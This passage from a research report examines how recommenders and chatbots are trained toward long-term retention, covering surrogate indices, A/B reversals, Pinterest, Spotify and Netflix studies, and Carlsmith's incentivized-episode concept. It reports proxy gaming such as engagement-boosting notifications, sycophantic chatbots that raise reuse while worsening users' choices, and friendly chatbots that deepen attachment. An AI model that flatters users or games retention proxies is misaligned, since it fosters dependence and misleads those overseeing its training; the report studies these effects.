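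The researchers trained part of the recommender to estimate the probability that a user was satisfied with an item. Because most survey answers are favourable, they gave three to five times as much weight to unfavourable ones. They then multiplied the engagement reward by the estimated probability, or set the reward to zero if the probability was below 0.75. Without this threshold, the system reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

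In a live test that lasted more than a month, five-star survey answers rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Dismissals of recommended items fell by 3.03%, although the reward did not include them. The main measure, engagement that users found satisfying, rose by 0.23%, but this is weaker evidence than the survey answers because it relies on another model's predictions of satisfaction.

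This system accounts for later behavior by adding up discounted rewards from the items a user goes on to consume. The satisfaction model doesn't extend that horizon, since it estimates missing opinions about items the user has already seen. Because the surveys cover recent items, they can detect disappointment soon after viewing but would miss regret that develops weeks later.

### Retention in the newest systems

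Several industry papers report changes in retention from A/B tests. *SWIM* (2026) describes a new model for choosing among candidate lists of videos in Kuaishou's main feed. In a seven-day test, the model raised time in the app by 0.351% and LT7, a measure of seven-day retention, by 0.048%. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), on a recommender at Kwai Brazil, reports gains of 0.12% in next-day retention and 0.19% in seven-day retention. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) equates an LT7 gain of about 0.162% with roughly one million more users per day, which helps explain why companies care about such small changes.

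Direct rewards for return visits are harder to find among recent systems, though Spotify's 60-day podcast reward comes close. Pinterest's engineers instead reward behaviour within a session that predicts a return, as described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) had proposed a similar approach at Google in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. The Pinterest paper also cites ranking models that use revisits to saved content as an additional training target.

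*RecoMind* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as still rare in web-scale recommenders, partly because converting an existing system is expensive and risky. RLUR avoided some of that difficulty by keeping Kuaishou's existing prediction models and learning only how to weight them.

### Influence on users

Most of these papers present the longer horizon as an engineering gain. Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction", and they value it because it raises the number of daily users. They don't discuss whether a system trained this way might change the people who use it.

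Liu and colleagues mention addictive content as a fault of optimizing for clicks. They argue that such content appeals to users at first but soon loses their affection, so a long-term measure such as retention should correct for it. In the ethics statement of *ResAct*, Xue and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They write that because their method increases how long and how often people use a product, "it will inevitably cause addiction issues". Qingpeng Cai of Kuaishou is an author of all three papers.

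Both views could be right about different content. A reward for return visits should make a kind of video rarer if people soon tire of it, and more common if it feeds a compulsive habit. None of the experiments measured which of these happened. The three papers with Cai as an author report return times, retention, clicks, likes and viewing time, but not whether people were glad they had returned or whether their tastes had shifted. Christakopoulou and colleagues asked users for their opinions of single items, but not of their use of the platform as a whole.

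As a safeguard, Xue and colleagues suggest using features such as a user's age to control the strength of personalization. They expect this to help only "to some extent" and did not test it.

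## How often do short-run and long-run results disagree?

Waiting for a delayed outcome is worthwhile only if it sometimes changes the decision. If the first week of an experiment nearly always pointed the same way as the first year, a company could rely on early signals and lose little. Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities how often short-run and long-run results disagree, at the workshop that led to their August 2026 paper. The organizers drafted propositions in advance, and the group spent eight hours discussing and refining them.

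Most participants did not think reversals were a common problem. In their experience, a change that raises a metric in a short test usually still raises it months later, though by a different amount. The paper cites a 2012 statement from Microsoft researchers that they could not find one experiment where a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. It also cites a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, in which the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time.

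Changes in the size of an effect are more common. When Pinterest introduced badging, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a change to the search history in the Chinese app WeChat whose positive effect shrank slightly and then held steady. WeChat's search team ran only two long experiments that each tested a single change in the period, including this one, because such experiments are expensive.

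Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Participants thought that published work exaggerates how often reversals happen, since a reversal makes a better story. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because companies tend to stop an experiment early if the results look bad. They therefore rarely find out whether a change that lost users' attention in the first fortnight would have regained it by the end of the year. The Netflix comparison also ends at two months, and some of the reversals below took longer to appear.

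### Where the direction changes

The participants named three exceptions. Some games charge players so heavily that revenue rises at first and then falls as players leave. In pricing experiments at Airbnb, the best price for a night depends on how far away the night is, so a short test can favour the wrong prices. The third exception, changes to the quality or relevance of content, matters most for systems that choose what people see.

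*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports two such cases. In one, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that push down poor content. Switching off the penalties for clickbait and "ad farms" made the biggest difference. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. The one-month figure comes from an internal Facebook document. The two-year result comes from a journalist's book, and the paper doesn't give its size. Facebook probably also changed its main feed during that time, so the later comparison may not measure only the effect of removing quality terms.

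YouTube demoted videos that it considered "trashy" or tabloid-like. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group without the change. A company that judged the change at three weeks on watch time alone would have cancelled it.

Facebook also ran an experiment for more than a year in which it sent users only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A notification can bring someone back within minutes, so sending fewer reduces visits immediately, while any benefit from annoying people less builds up gradually.

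The best-documented case is from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment on 2.2 million users in early 2011. About half got an older and deliberately worse ranking algorithm. On the first day, this group made over 2% more distinct queries per session because people had to rephrase their searches. Their sessions per user also rose for three days, then began to fall. Over the whole experiment, the group used Bing on 0.335% fewer days.

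The early rise in sessions was too small to be statistically significant, and the later fall took almost two weeks to reach significance. The result is therefore compatible with the Microsoft researchers' statement that no significant effect had ever reversed. The number of queries was the misleading signal. It was clearly up from the first day, so a developer who took more queries to mean a better search engine would have preferred the worse one.

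Companies face a similar temptation with advertising, since showing more ads brings in more money today. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studied whether people who see poor ads on Google's search pages gradually learn to ignore ads. In an ordinary A/B test, this learning is hard to separate from the immediate effect of the ads on the page. The researchers therefore ended each test with a period in which both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

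To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the new version to a new random set of users each day, for that day only, and compared them with people who had seen it all along. The studies usually ran for about three months. Google used the findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the learning to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked.

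### Why retention responds slowly

According to the workshop participants, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, as the learned effects in Google's ad studies roughly did, a seven-day test would get the direction right but show only about 15% of the eventual effect, compared with half after 30 days and 88% after 90.

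The direction of an effect may be enough for a launch decision, but its size also matters when a company adds several signals into one reward, as in the cover-letter example. Clicks respond to a change at once, so the reward includes nearly all of the effect on them, while a seven-day measure of return includes only the first part of a slow effect. Unless the company gives returns extra weight, training will undervalue whatever brings people back over months.

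The Bing experiment suggests one reason for the delay. Most searches looked much the same under the worse algorithm, so many users had not yet noticed anything wrong. Song and colleagues compared about 5,000 people who first saw clearly worse results after the third week with similar users in the control group. The affected users' daily sessions dropped by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% at the worst point. An average over all users can move slowly even if each person reacts quickly, because people run into the problem at different times.

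Short tests also overrepresent frequent users. Someone who opens an app twice a month may not appear in a seven-day test, although this is the kind of user a company might most want to keep.

Even short-run retention can be a poor guide to long-run retention. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) proves that an A/B test can show more users staying while the new algorithm permanently damages the system's ability to keep them. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an app has 100 casual users, half of whom return each week, and 100 committed users, 95% of whom do. A new algorithm raises the return rate to 56% for casual users and lowers it to 93% for committed users. After one week, 149 people have returned instead of 145, so the test looks like a success.

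A user who returns each week with probability q stays for 1/(1 − q) weeks on average. The casual users' average stay rises from 2 weeks to about 2.3, but the committed users' falls from 20 weeks to about 14.3. Overall, the app loses a quarter of its total weeks of use. A one-week test counts each return once, so it doesn't measure how small differences in return rates compound among the people who stay longest.

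### Does coming back mean that users benefit?

The Kuaishou researchers disagreed about whether a reward for return visits would weed out addictive content or make it more common. The experiments above favour the first view, since the poor content attracted attention at first but lost it later. Cunningham and colleagues drew on an earlier workshop of 18 participants, with seven platforms represented. Most participants believed that many kinds of quality signal significantly increase long-term retention. Several platforms reported that retention correlated with at least one of their models of how users would answer a survey question about an item, such as whether it was worth their time. Other survey questions showed no such correlation, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on the point.

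Even the strongest public cases are somewhat indirect. The Facebook and YouTube results that Cunningham and colleagues describe are for overall activity and watch time, not the number of people who came back. Bing did count active days, but it tested a worse search engine, which people eventually used less, as would be expected.

Ranking by predicted engagement raises retention too. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order, and over the next three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that companies rank by engagement because it is good for long-term retention, and that it is "not universally bad for users either". But many workshop participants had found that items with higher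 predicted engagement tend to be lower in quality. If predicted engagement and quality both raise retention, a company can't tell from a rise in retention which of them it has increased.

People's answers about how satisfied they are hardly change, which limits their use as a check on retention. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions, and the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% as a result. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new feed and a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading such results as proof that platforms have no effect on well-being. The results also mean that retention can rise or fall without any detectable change in well-being to compare it with.

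Removing the platform altogether has a larger effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. These users' well-being rose, but they knew less about the news. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. Before the experiment, they would have counted as successes on any retention metric. The break may have weakened a habit or taught them that they could do without Facebook. Either way, their earlier visits overstated how much they were getting from it.

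Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could misread their return visits. Platforms learn what users want by watching what they do, but people with inconsistent preferences often do things they regret.

Chatbots may widen the gap between short-run and long-run results. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions act like a friend and others more distant. The friendly versions were more engaging by 11 points out of 100 in the first session but by only 4 points in the twentieth. People who used them nevertheless grew sadder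 about ending their conversations and finished the month more inclined to seek out AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the distant versions.

In 23% of all participants, attachment to the chatbot grew while enjoyment of it declined. This happened with the distant versions too, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the friendly versions caused about one extra case for every 23 people. Participants were following a schedule, so the study measured their feelings and intentions but not how often they would have come back on their own.

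Flattery has a similar effect on people's intentions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, in one of which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were more likely to use it again. Part of the harm from such advice falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never use the chatbot and so cannot affect its retention figures.

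These cases may differ from the search experiment in whether users can tell that something is wrong. Someone who searches for a login page knows whether they have found it and can easily switch to another search engine, while someone who is told they were right in an argument has no similar way to check. Retention probably tracks benefit best where people can judge the result for themselves and have a good alternative, although none of these experiments compared the two situations directly.

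A longer measurement window would not necessarily help with the friendly chatbot. Users found it less appealing as the month went on, so a company that asked for ratings in the fourth week would get lower ones than in the first. But users' wish for AI companionship had grown by then, and a company that counted return visits over the same month might reward the model for that growth.

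## How do learned predictors of long-term outcomes become immediate rewards?

A company that wants its system to bring people back months from now can't wait months to judge every recommendation. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed two million people who rarely visited a recommendation platform with billions of users. Only about 2.3% of them had become frequent visitors five months later. Over ten months, users who became frequent visitors took about 15 weeks on average to do so.

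Companies usually fit a model to old records that include the long-run outcome, so the model learns which early behaviour tends to come before that outcome. The model can then score a new recommendation or reply within minutes or days, and the company uses the score as the reward in training.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, work out when a prediction of a long-run outcome can replace the outcome itself. They combine two datasets. A recent experiment records each person's treatment and what they did soon afterwards, but not yet the long-run outcome. Older records contain the same early measurements and the long-run outcome, but not the treatment.

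Let S be the early measurements, X the person's background before the treatment, and Y the long-run outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome, in the old records, of people with a given background and given early measurements:

μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

Researchers calculate this number for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages for treated and untreated people. The difference equals the treatment's average effect on Y if three assumptions hold. Below, W is the treatment, P records which data set a person belongs to, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's values of Y with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding values of S.

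| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)), given X, in the experiment | Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would respond |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the experiment | For people with the same background and early measurements, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome |
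| Comparability | P ⊥ Y, given S and X | The same early behaviour goes with the same outcomes in both data sets |

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption, but surrogacy is harder to meet. It normally requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the early measurements, and that no hidden trait influence both those measurements and the outcome. Researchers can't detect a violation in either data set, because the experiment lacks the outcome and the old records lack the treatment.

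The idea of surrogacy comes from medicine. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), R. L. Prentice asked when a trial could use an early measurement in place of the "true" endpoint, typically the occurrence of a disease. His criterion was that the rate of the disease must not depend on the treatment once we know the history of the surrogate. Tumour size would fail this criterion as a surrogate for survival if a cancer drug shrank tumours but damaged the heart, because two patients with equally small tumours would have different chances of living depending on whether they took the drug.

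### A forecast with the wrong sign

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company behind the cover-letter chatbot wants people to still be using it after six months. Its only proxy is whether they return within seven days. In its old records, 60% of people who returned within seven days were still users at six months, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The index is therefore 0.60 for anyone who returns and 0.20 for anyone who doesn't.

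Within the week, 40% of users return after reply A, the finished letter, and 55% return after reply B, the draft with an offer to settle the last paragraph tomorrow. The average index is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.36 for A and 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.42 for B. If the assumptions hold, six more users in every hundred will stay with B than with A.

But many of B's users may return only to finish the letter. Suppose only 46% of those who return after B are still users at six months. B also annoys some of the people who don't return, so only 16% of them come back to the chatbot later. B then keeps 32.5% of users, fewer than A.

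A second proxy, whether returning users start a new task, would help. In the old records, three-quarters of returning users did, and 70% of these were still users at six months, compared with 30% of those who only finished an old task. After reply B, only 40% of returning users start a new task.

| Share still using the chatbot at six months | Reply A | Reply B | Effect of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
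| Forecast from seven-day return alone | 36% | 42% | +6 points |
| Forecast from return and new tasks | 36% | 34.3% | −1.7 points |
| Actual result | 36% | 32.5% | −3.5 points |

The better forecast correctly predicts a loss but underestimates it, because neither proxy measures the annoyance of people who stayed away. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If the old records come from informative adverts, clicks will predict purchases, but a clickbait advert gets clicks without creating any interest in the product. They recommend adding the time people spend on the website as a second surrogate, which should reduce the error but may not remove it. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) extend this approach to cases with many noisy proxies, using regression methods that shrink the proxies' weights.

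A forecast can also fail because of a hidden trait. People applying for many jobs are more likely to return to the chatbot in the first week and to still be using it months later. They account for part of the gap between 60% and 20%. A reply that persuades someone with a single application to come back doesn't give that person more jobs to apply for, so the index overstates how much the extra visit increases later use.

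Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-run results for one location, Riverside, and built the index from records of three others. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's measured long-run effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. The index is more precise because it leaves out later ups and downs that the early measurements don't predict. Athey and colleagues don't assume that the same index would work elsewhere, and suggest building a library of indices that researchers have checked for particular kinds of programme.

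### From forecasts to decisions

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) extended the surrogate index from estimating the effect of one treatment to finding the best treatment for each person. The goal was to choose which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount to maximize revenue over three years.

In their proof, V(π) is the average long-run outcome under a policy π, and Ṽ(π) is the average surrogate index under the same policy. If the three assumptions hold for every action the policy might take, then Ṽ(π) = V(π) for every policy. The policy with the highest average index therefore also has the best average long-run outcome.

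They also show that the index only has to rank the available actions correctly for each type of customer, even if it gets the size of an effect wrong. A company loses only on customers for whom the index ranks the wrong action first. In the chatbot example, the forecast based on return alone ranks B first, so a company that optimized it would give everyone B and lose 3.5 users in every hundred.

In August 2018, the *Globe* ran an experiment on about 45,000 subscribers, cutting the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for 806 of them. Yang and colleagues used six months of payments and reading habits to predict three-year revenue, and called this prediction a surrogate index. The policy they learned would give the discount to 21% of subscribers and raise predicted revenue by $40 per subscriber over three years. A second experiment in 2019, with six different offers, led to a policy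 with a predicted gain of $30 per subscriber. Yang and colleagues put the total gain at $4–5 million, but they calculated it from the surrogate index, so it isn't evidence that the index was accurate.

Yang and colleagues got better evidence after 18 months, when they could compare a policy trained on predicted 18-month revenue with one trained on actual revenue. The policy trained on predictions earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. Policies trained directly on early revenue did not do detectably better than offering no discounts. An index built from only the first month of data also did badly, probably because the discount was still running and subscribers had not yet reacted to the return to full price.

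### Proxies as rewards

Wang and colleagues used early signals as rewards for a recommender trained with reinforcement learning. They first fitted a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from only the first four weeks of behaviour which infrequent visitors would become frequent ones five months later. Given one user who made the change and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had consumed similar amounts at the start, it did so 57% to 63% of the time.

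Two of the most useful signals were the variety of topics a user consumed and how soon the user came back to the homepage. For variety, Wang and colleagues changed the recommender's original reward R₀ to

R = R₀ · exp[ 5(D_after − D_before) ]

where D is the entropy of the user's topics over two weeks, a measure that rises as consumption spreads across more topics. Suppose someone has watched nine cooking videos and then watches one about travel. If each video has a single topic, D rises from 0 to 0.33, and the reward for the travel video is about five times its original value. A tenth cooking video would get only the original reward.

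The other version multiplied the reward by 11 if the user returned to the homepage within a set time and then watched or read something properly. That outcome is still delayed, but by much less than five months. The variety reward is available as soon as the user consumes the item.

In live tests, both rewards increased how often people visited. The gains from the homepage reward came mainly from infrequent visitors. Those from the variety reward grew during the experiment, but the test tracked a proxy for long-term visiting, so it didn't directly confirm the five-month forecast. Wang and colleagues also argued that a signal is more likely to be a cause if it stays important when they resample the users. That is weak evidence, because a hidden trait such as having more free time would affect every resample.

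*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a similar process at Pinterest. Engineers there took people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and predicted which of them would use it on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% of them did.

When the engineers compared each user's activity with that user's own past, light engagement with many categories predicted more use later. When they also adjusted for how many items the user had seen, it predicted less use. Clicks showed the same reversal. Saving posts and exploring related posts in depth predicted more use under both measures, so the engineers built rewards around these deeper actions. They also rewarded engagement with a new kind of interest and penalized posts that people opened and abandoned almost immediately.

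On the home feed, rewarding posts that led to later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%. A version based on saves raised it by 0.16%. Weekly active users rose by 0.1% in the tests of these rewards.

The engineers first set the threshold for the abandoned-post penalty at one second, based on their offline analysis, and launched it for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, and only longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among less regular users. Half a second worked better for these users. After the engineers changed the threshold and adjusted the penalty's weight, a month-long test showed 0.16% more meaningful sessions, with positive trends in daily and weekly use for both groups.

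### Updating the forecast as results arrive

A company can update its forecast of a long-term outcome as it observes more of that outcome, instead of choosing between an early proxy and the full result. In the Spotify podcast system that Zhang and colleagues describe, the outcome covers 60 days. A week after someone discovers a show, Spotify knows what the listener did on those seven days and has to predict only the other 53.

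The researchers used older shows to learn how listening usually develops and how strongly one day's listening predicts another's. The system bases its initial forecast for a new show on this pattern, with an allowance for uncertainty. A Bayesian filter then revises the forecast and its uncertainty with each new observation. If the first listeners return unusually often, the forecast for later days rises by an amount that depends on how well early listening predicted later listening for older shows.

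This method treats the early days of listening as imperfect evidence about the final result, so early listening doesn't have to satisfy the surrogacy assumption. The method does need a good starting pattern. In simulations with Spotify data, the filter did much better than an algorithm that waited 60 days for complete results, but with an uninformative starting pattern it did only about as well as that algorithm. An algorithm that used only whether people returned on the second day made poor choices throughout.

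Spotify then ran a two-month live test of the new system against its existing one, which had to wait 60 days before it could learn from a new discovery. Both systems ranked each show by multiplying the probability that the user would try it by the number of days they were then expected to listen. For recently released shows, the new system increased 60-day listening by more than 50% per recommendation shown. Across all shows, listening time rose by more than 10%, although slightly fewer recommendations led someone to try a show. These figures measure what users did over the 60 days, so they are stronger evidence than a rise in predicted reward. After further tests, Spotify adopted the method for all users.

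### Checking forecasts against later results

The broadest of these checks is the Netflix analysis that Sigerson and colleagues cite for its 95% agreement between short and long tests. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 test arms, versions that Netflix had compared with a control. They used 14 days of data to predict each user's average daily outcome over 63 days, and checked whether the prediction led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual 63-day result.

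The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the arms had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, and a method that always reported no effect would have agreed with the long test that often. For launch decisions, a more useful measure is how well the index identified the arms with a significant positive effect, which Netflix would have launched. It found 65% of them, and 79% of the arms it selected were correct choices. It never selected an arm that turned out to be significantly harmful.

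The researchers argue that missing a third of the good changes can be worthwhile, because a company can run more tests if each takes two weeks. They estimate that the company would need about 53% more tests to achieve the same total gain. Their task was easier than predicting a distant outcome, though, because the first 14 days were part of the 63-day average.

The workshop participants whose views Sigerson and colleagues collected also found simple forecasts hard to beat. They often used an "autosurrogate", their term for the short-run version of the long-run metric, such as this week's active days to predict active days in six months. They distrusted complicated indices partly because managers want to know why a number changed. But they agreed that simple forecasts can fail when the outcome is rare, such as a travel booking, or when a company launches a radically new product.

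They expected indices learned from ordinary usage records to be biased, because people with more free time are both more active now and more likely to stay. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, several methods based on such records gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two organizations nevertheless reported that their indices usually led to good launch decisions. The bias is easy to overlook because predictions vary less than real outcomes, which makes the confidence intervals narrow. These intervals account for statistical noise but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

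Learning from past experiments avoids some of this confounding, but few companies have enough long experiments to do it well. A company needs at least as many experiments as proxies in the index, and the experiments must resemble the change it wants to assess. Even then, chance can create a misleading pattern. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will score higher on both the proxy and the long-run outcome, even when the treatment does nothing.

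Another problem is that permanent changes, such as a new ranking algorithm, violate surrogacy because they keep affecting people after the company has measured the proxies. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* tries to address this by applying surrogates repeatedly, linking past treatments to later outcomes one period at a time. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment for building or checking an index.

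### Why optimization can break a good forecast

One workshop participant gave an example of what they called "metric gaming". Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised engagement on day 7 also tended to raise it on day 60. A team therefore adopts day-7 engagement as its target and starts sending users a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day 7, but many do so only because of the notification. In the old data, a day-7 visit suggested that someone found the app useful or was forming a habit. The notification can prompt a visit without either being true, so the forecast for day 60 is too high.

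The forecast may have been accurate for the changes the company used to make, but it fails because the notification raises the proxy in a new way, which violates surrogacy, comparability or both. Yang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out this failure, since it requires the assumptions to hold for every action the policy could choose. The Netflix study doesn't rule it out either, because it checked forecasts on past tests and did not train a system to maximize the forecast.

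Choosing the action with the highest forecast also favours actions whose forecasts are too high by chance. Suppose a company compares many possible changes whose true effects and forecast errors are independent, equally variable and normally distributed around zero. On average, half of the winning change's predicted gain will be error and half will be real, so the company still benefits. But if one action has an unusually large error, as the weekly notification might, the company is likely to pick it even if it does no good.

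Reinforcement learning carries this search much further than a series of launch decisions does, because it adjusts a policy over many rounds and can produce behaviour that is rare or absent in the old records. For example, a recommender trained on Wang and colleagues' variety reward could score well by getting people to sample many topics briefly. Pinterest's analysis suggests that such browsing may be a bad sign, although Wang and colleagues' live tests didn't show this failure.

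A company can retrain the predictor on what happened after the policy changed. Once enough users have received the weekly notifications, the new data will show that their day-7 visits are a weaker sign of long-term retention. But the company has to wait until day 60 for that data, and in the meantime it may be training the policy on the mistaken forecast every day.

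## Does rewarding a prediction create a shorter horizon than rewarding the outcome itself?

A team that trains on a day-60 forecast computed from day-7 engagement could describe its horizon as seven days or sixty. Nothing after day 7 can change the reward. But the team chose day-7 engagement as a predictor of day-60 engagement, and if the prediction holds, training will favour whatever keeps people engaged for two months.

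### The latest input

Suppose a company fits a predictor f to old records, never changes it, and rewards each reply with f(Z), where Z is all the predictor's inputs. An event can change this reward only by changing Z. If the company records the last item in Z at time L after the reply, nothing that happens after L can affect the update, however far ahead f forecasts.

If a predictor takes only the transcript as input, the measurement window ends when the conversation does, even if it predicts whether the user will still be subscribed in a year. Adding a single later input, such as whether the user opened the app on day 14, extends the window to that day, however little weight the input has.

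If the Netflix forecasts that Zhang and colleagues tested were used as a training reward, the reward would have a 14-day window, even though the forecasts estimate a 63-day average. In one version, the researchers fitted the forecasting model to the same users' behaviour in the 63 days before the experiment, so the tested algorithm could not have affected that data.

Pinterest's rewards cover a shorter period. One reward in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots between a recommendation and the end of the session. The engineers want people to return over the following weeks, but a return can't change this reward.

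### When a forecast does the work of the outcome

Now suppose the predictor is perfect, so that f(x, a) equals m(x, a), the average outcome when the policy gives reply a to conversation x. Then

E[ f(x, a) · ∇log π(a|x) ] = E[ Y · ∇log π(a|x) ]

On average, the update is the same whether the company rewards the forecast or waits for the outcome Y. In the cover-letter example, the company could give reply B a reward of 0.55 as soon as the conversation ends, or wait a week and give it a reward of 1 for each of the 55 users in every hundred who return. The chatbot would learn the same preference for B either way, but the reward would be less noisy with the forecast.

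Carlsmith considers a case in a footnote where a model acts at time t1. At t2, a human supervisor who is extremely good at forecasting predicts how many gold coins the action will have produced by t5, and training uses this prediction to update the model at t3. If the prediction is perfect, the update could be identical to one made after counting the coins. Carlsmith grants that the incentivized episode should then plausibly extend to t5, but he chooses to limit the concept to consequences that occur and then influence the update. He also warns that predictions are one way developers might end up "training long-horizon optimizers using fairly short incentivized episodes".

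He also gives a business example, in which a company immediately rewards a model for actions that look likely to raise long-term profit. The model might learn to pursue the reward itself. But if the oversight is good enough, the policy that earns the most reward might be one that optimizes for long-term profit.

Carlsmith's narrower definition is useful because the two kinds of reward differ when a forecast is wrong. If the chatbot happened to give a reply that changed nothing in the first week but brought users back in month four, a reward for actual month-four visits would reinforce that reply, while a fixed predictor that takes only first-week behaviour would not. Training on a fixed predictor can exploit long-run patterns already in the old records, but it can't discover new ones. It can still discover new ways to raise the predictor's inputs, as with the weekly notification.

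The correlations in the records may also be weak. At Pinterest, saving a post or opening it for a closer look tends to come before a longer session. The median time to return was about 2.2 hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes than for people with shorter sessions. Pinterest's engineers describe this evidence as observational. A recommender that produces more saves will optimize over a longer horizon only to the extent that the saves cause people to return.

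### Retraining the predictor

Companies have a good reason to update a predictor. As the Pinterest paper points out, users' interests change, and a fixed proxy for retention can stop tracking the behaviour that matters. But if a company refits the predictor to data from people who have used the current policy, later events can influence training again.

Suppose a chatbot gives a reply in January, and the company uses the user's activity in July to refit its predictor. The January reply's reward stays the same unless the company rescores old conversations, but similar replies in August will get higher or lower rewards because of what the January reply led to. The updates depend causally on events six months after an action, so on Carlsmith's definition the incentivized episode plausibly extends that far.

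How strongly those events affect the policy depends on the predictor's inputs. In the invented example from the previous section, the forecast based on seven-day return favoured reply B, although B kept 32.5% of users for six months and A kept 36%. Suppose training moves everyone to B and the company refits the forecast to the results. Of B's users, 46% of those who returned within the week stayed for six months, as did 16% of the others. The new forecast is correct for B, at 32.5%. But only 40% of A's users returned within the week, so the forecast for A is 0.40 × 0.46 + 0.60 × 0.16 = 28%, and B still has the higher forecast.

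The refitted predictor is accurate about the policy in use but wrong about the alternative, because it has no input that distinguishes A's users from B's. If the company adds the transcript as an input and keeps the old records, the predictor can learn that A goes with 36% and B with 32.5%. Training then favors A again. The correction comes six months late, but the long-run result now determines which reply the chatbot learns to give.

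The one-step update would not teach the chatbot to make future predictors give higher scores. If its replies made all users more loyal, the next predictor might score everything higher. But this would raise the reward for every later reply equally, so it would cancel out of the update, like yesterday's gift in Carlsmith's game.

Regularly refitting the predictor makes the system resemble actor-critic learning, in which the policy (the actor) learns from a value function (the critic) that keeps learning from what happens after the policy's choices. Each update uses a prediction, but the method as a whole optimizes long-run reward.

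Maystre and colleagues similarly consider a surrogate index close in spirit to an approximate value function. They compare surrogacy to the Markov assumption, which says that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. They see mainly a difference of detail, since a surrogate index usually combines a few hand-picked measurements, while a value function is often a neural network with many inputs. Their podcast recommender makes one round of improvements to the existing system, whereas a company that refits its predictor after each round can keep improving towards the long-run outcome.

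### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues want to keep the foresight but cut the link to later events. They call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In situation s, it trains the policy to choose the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

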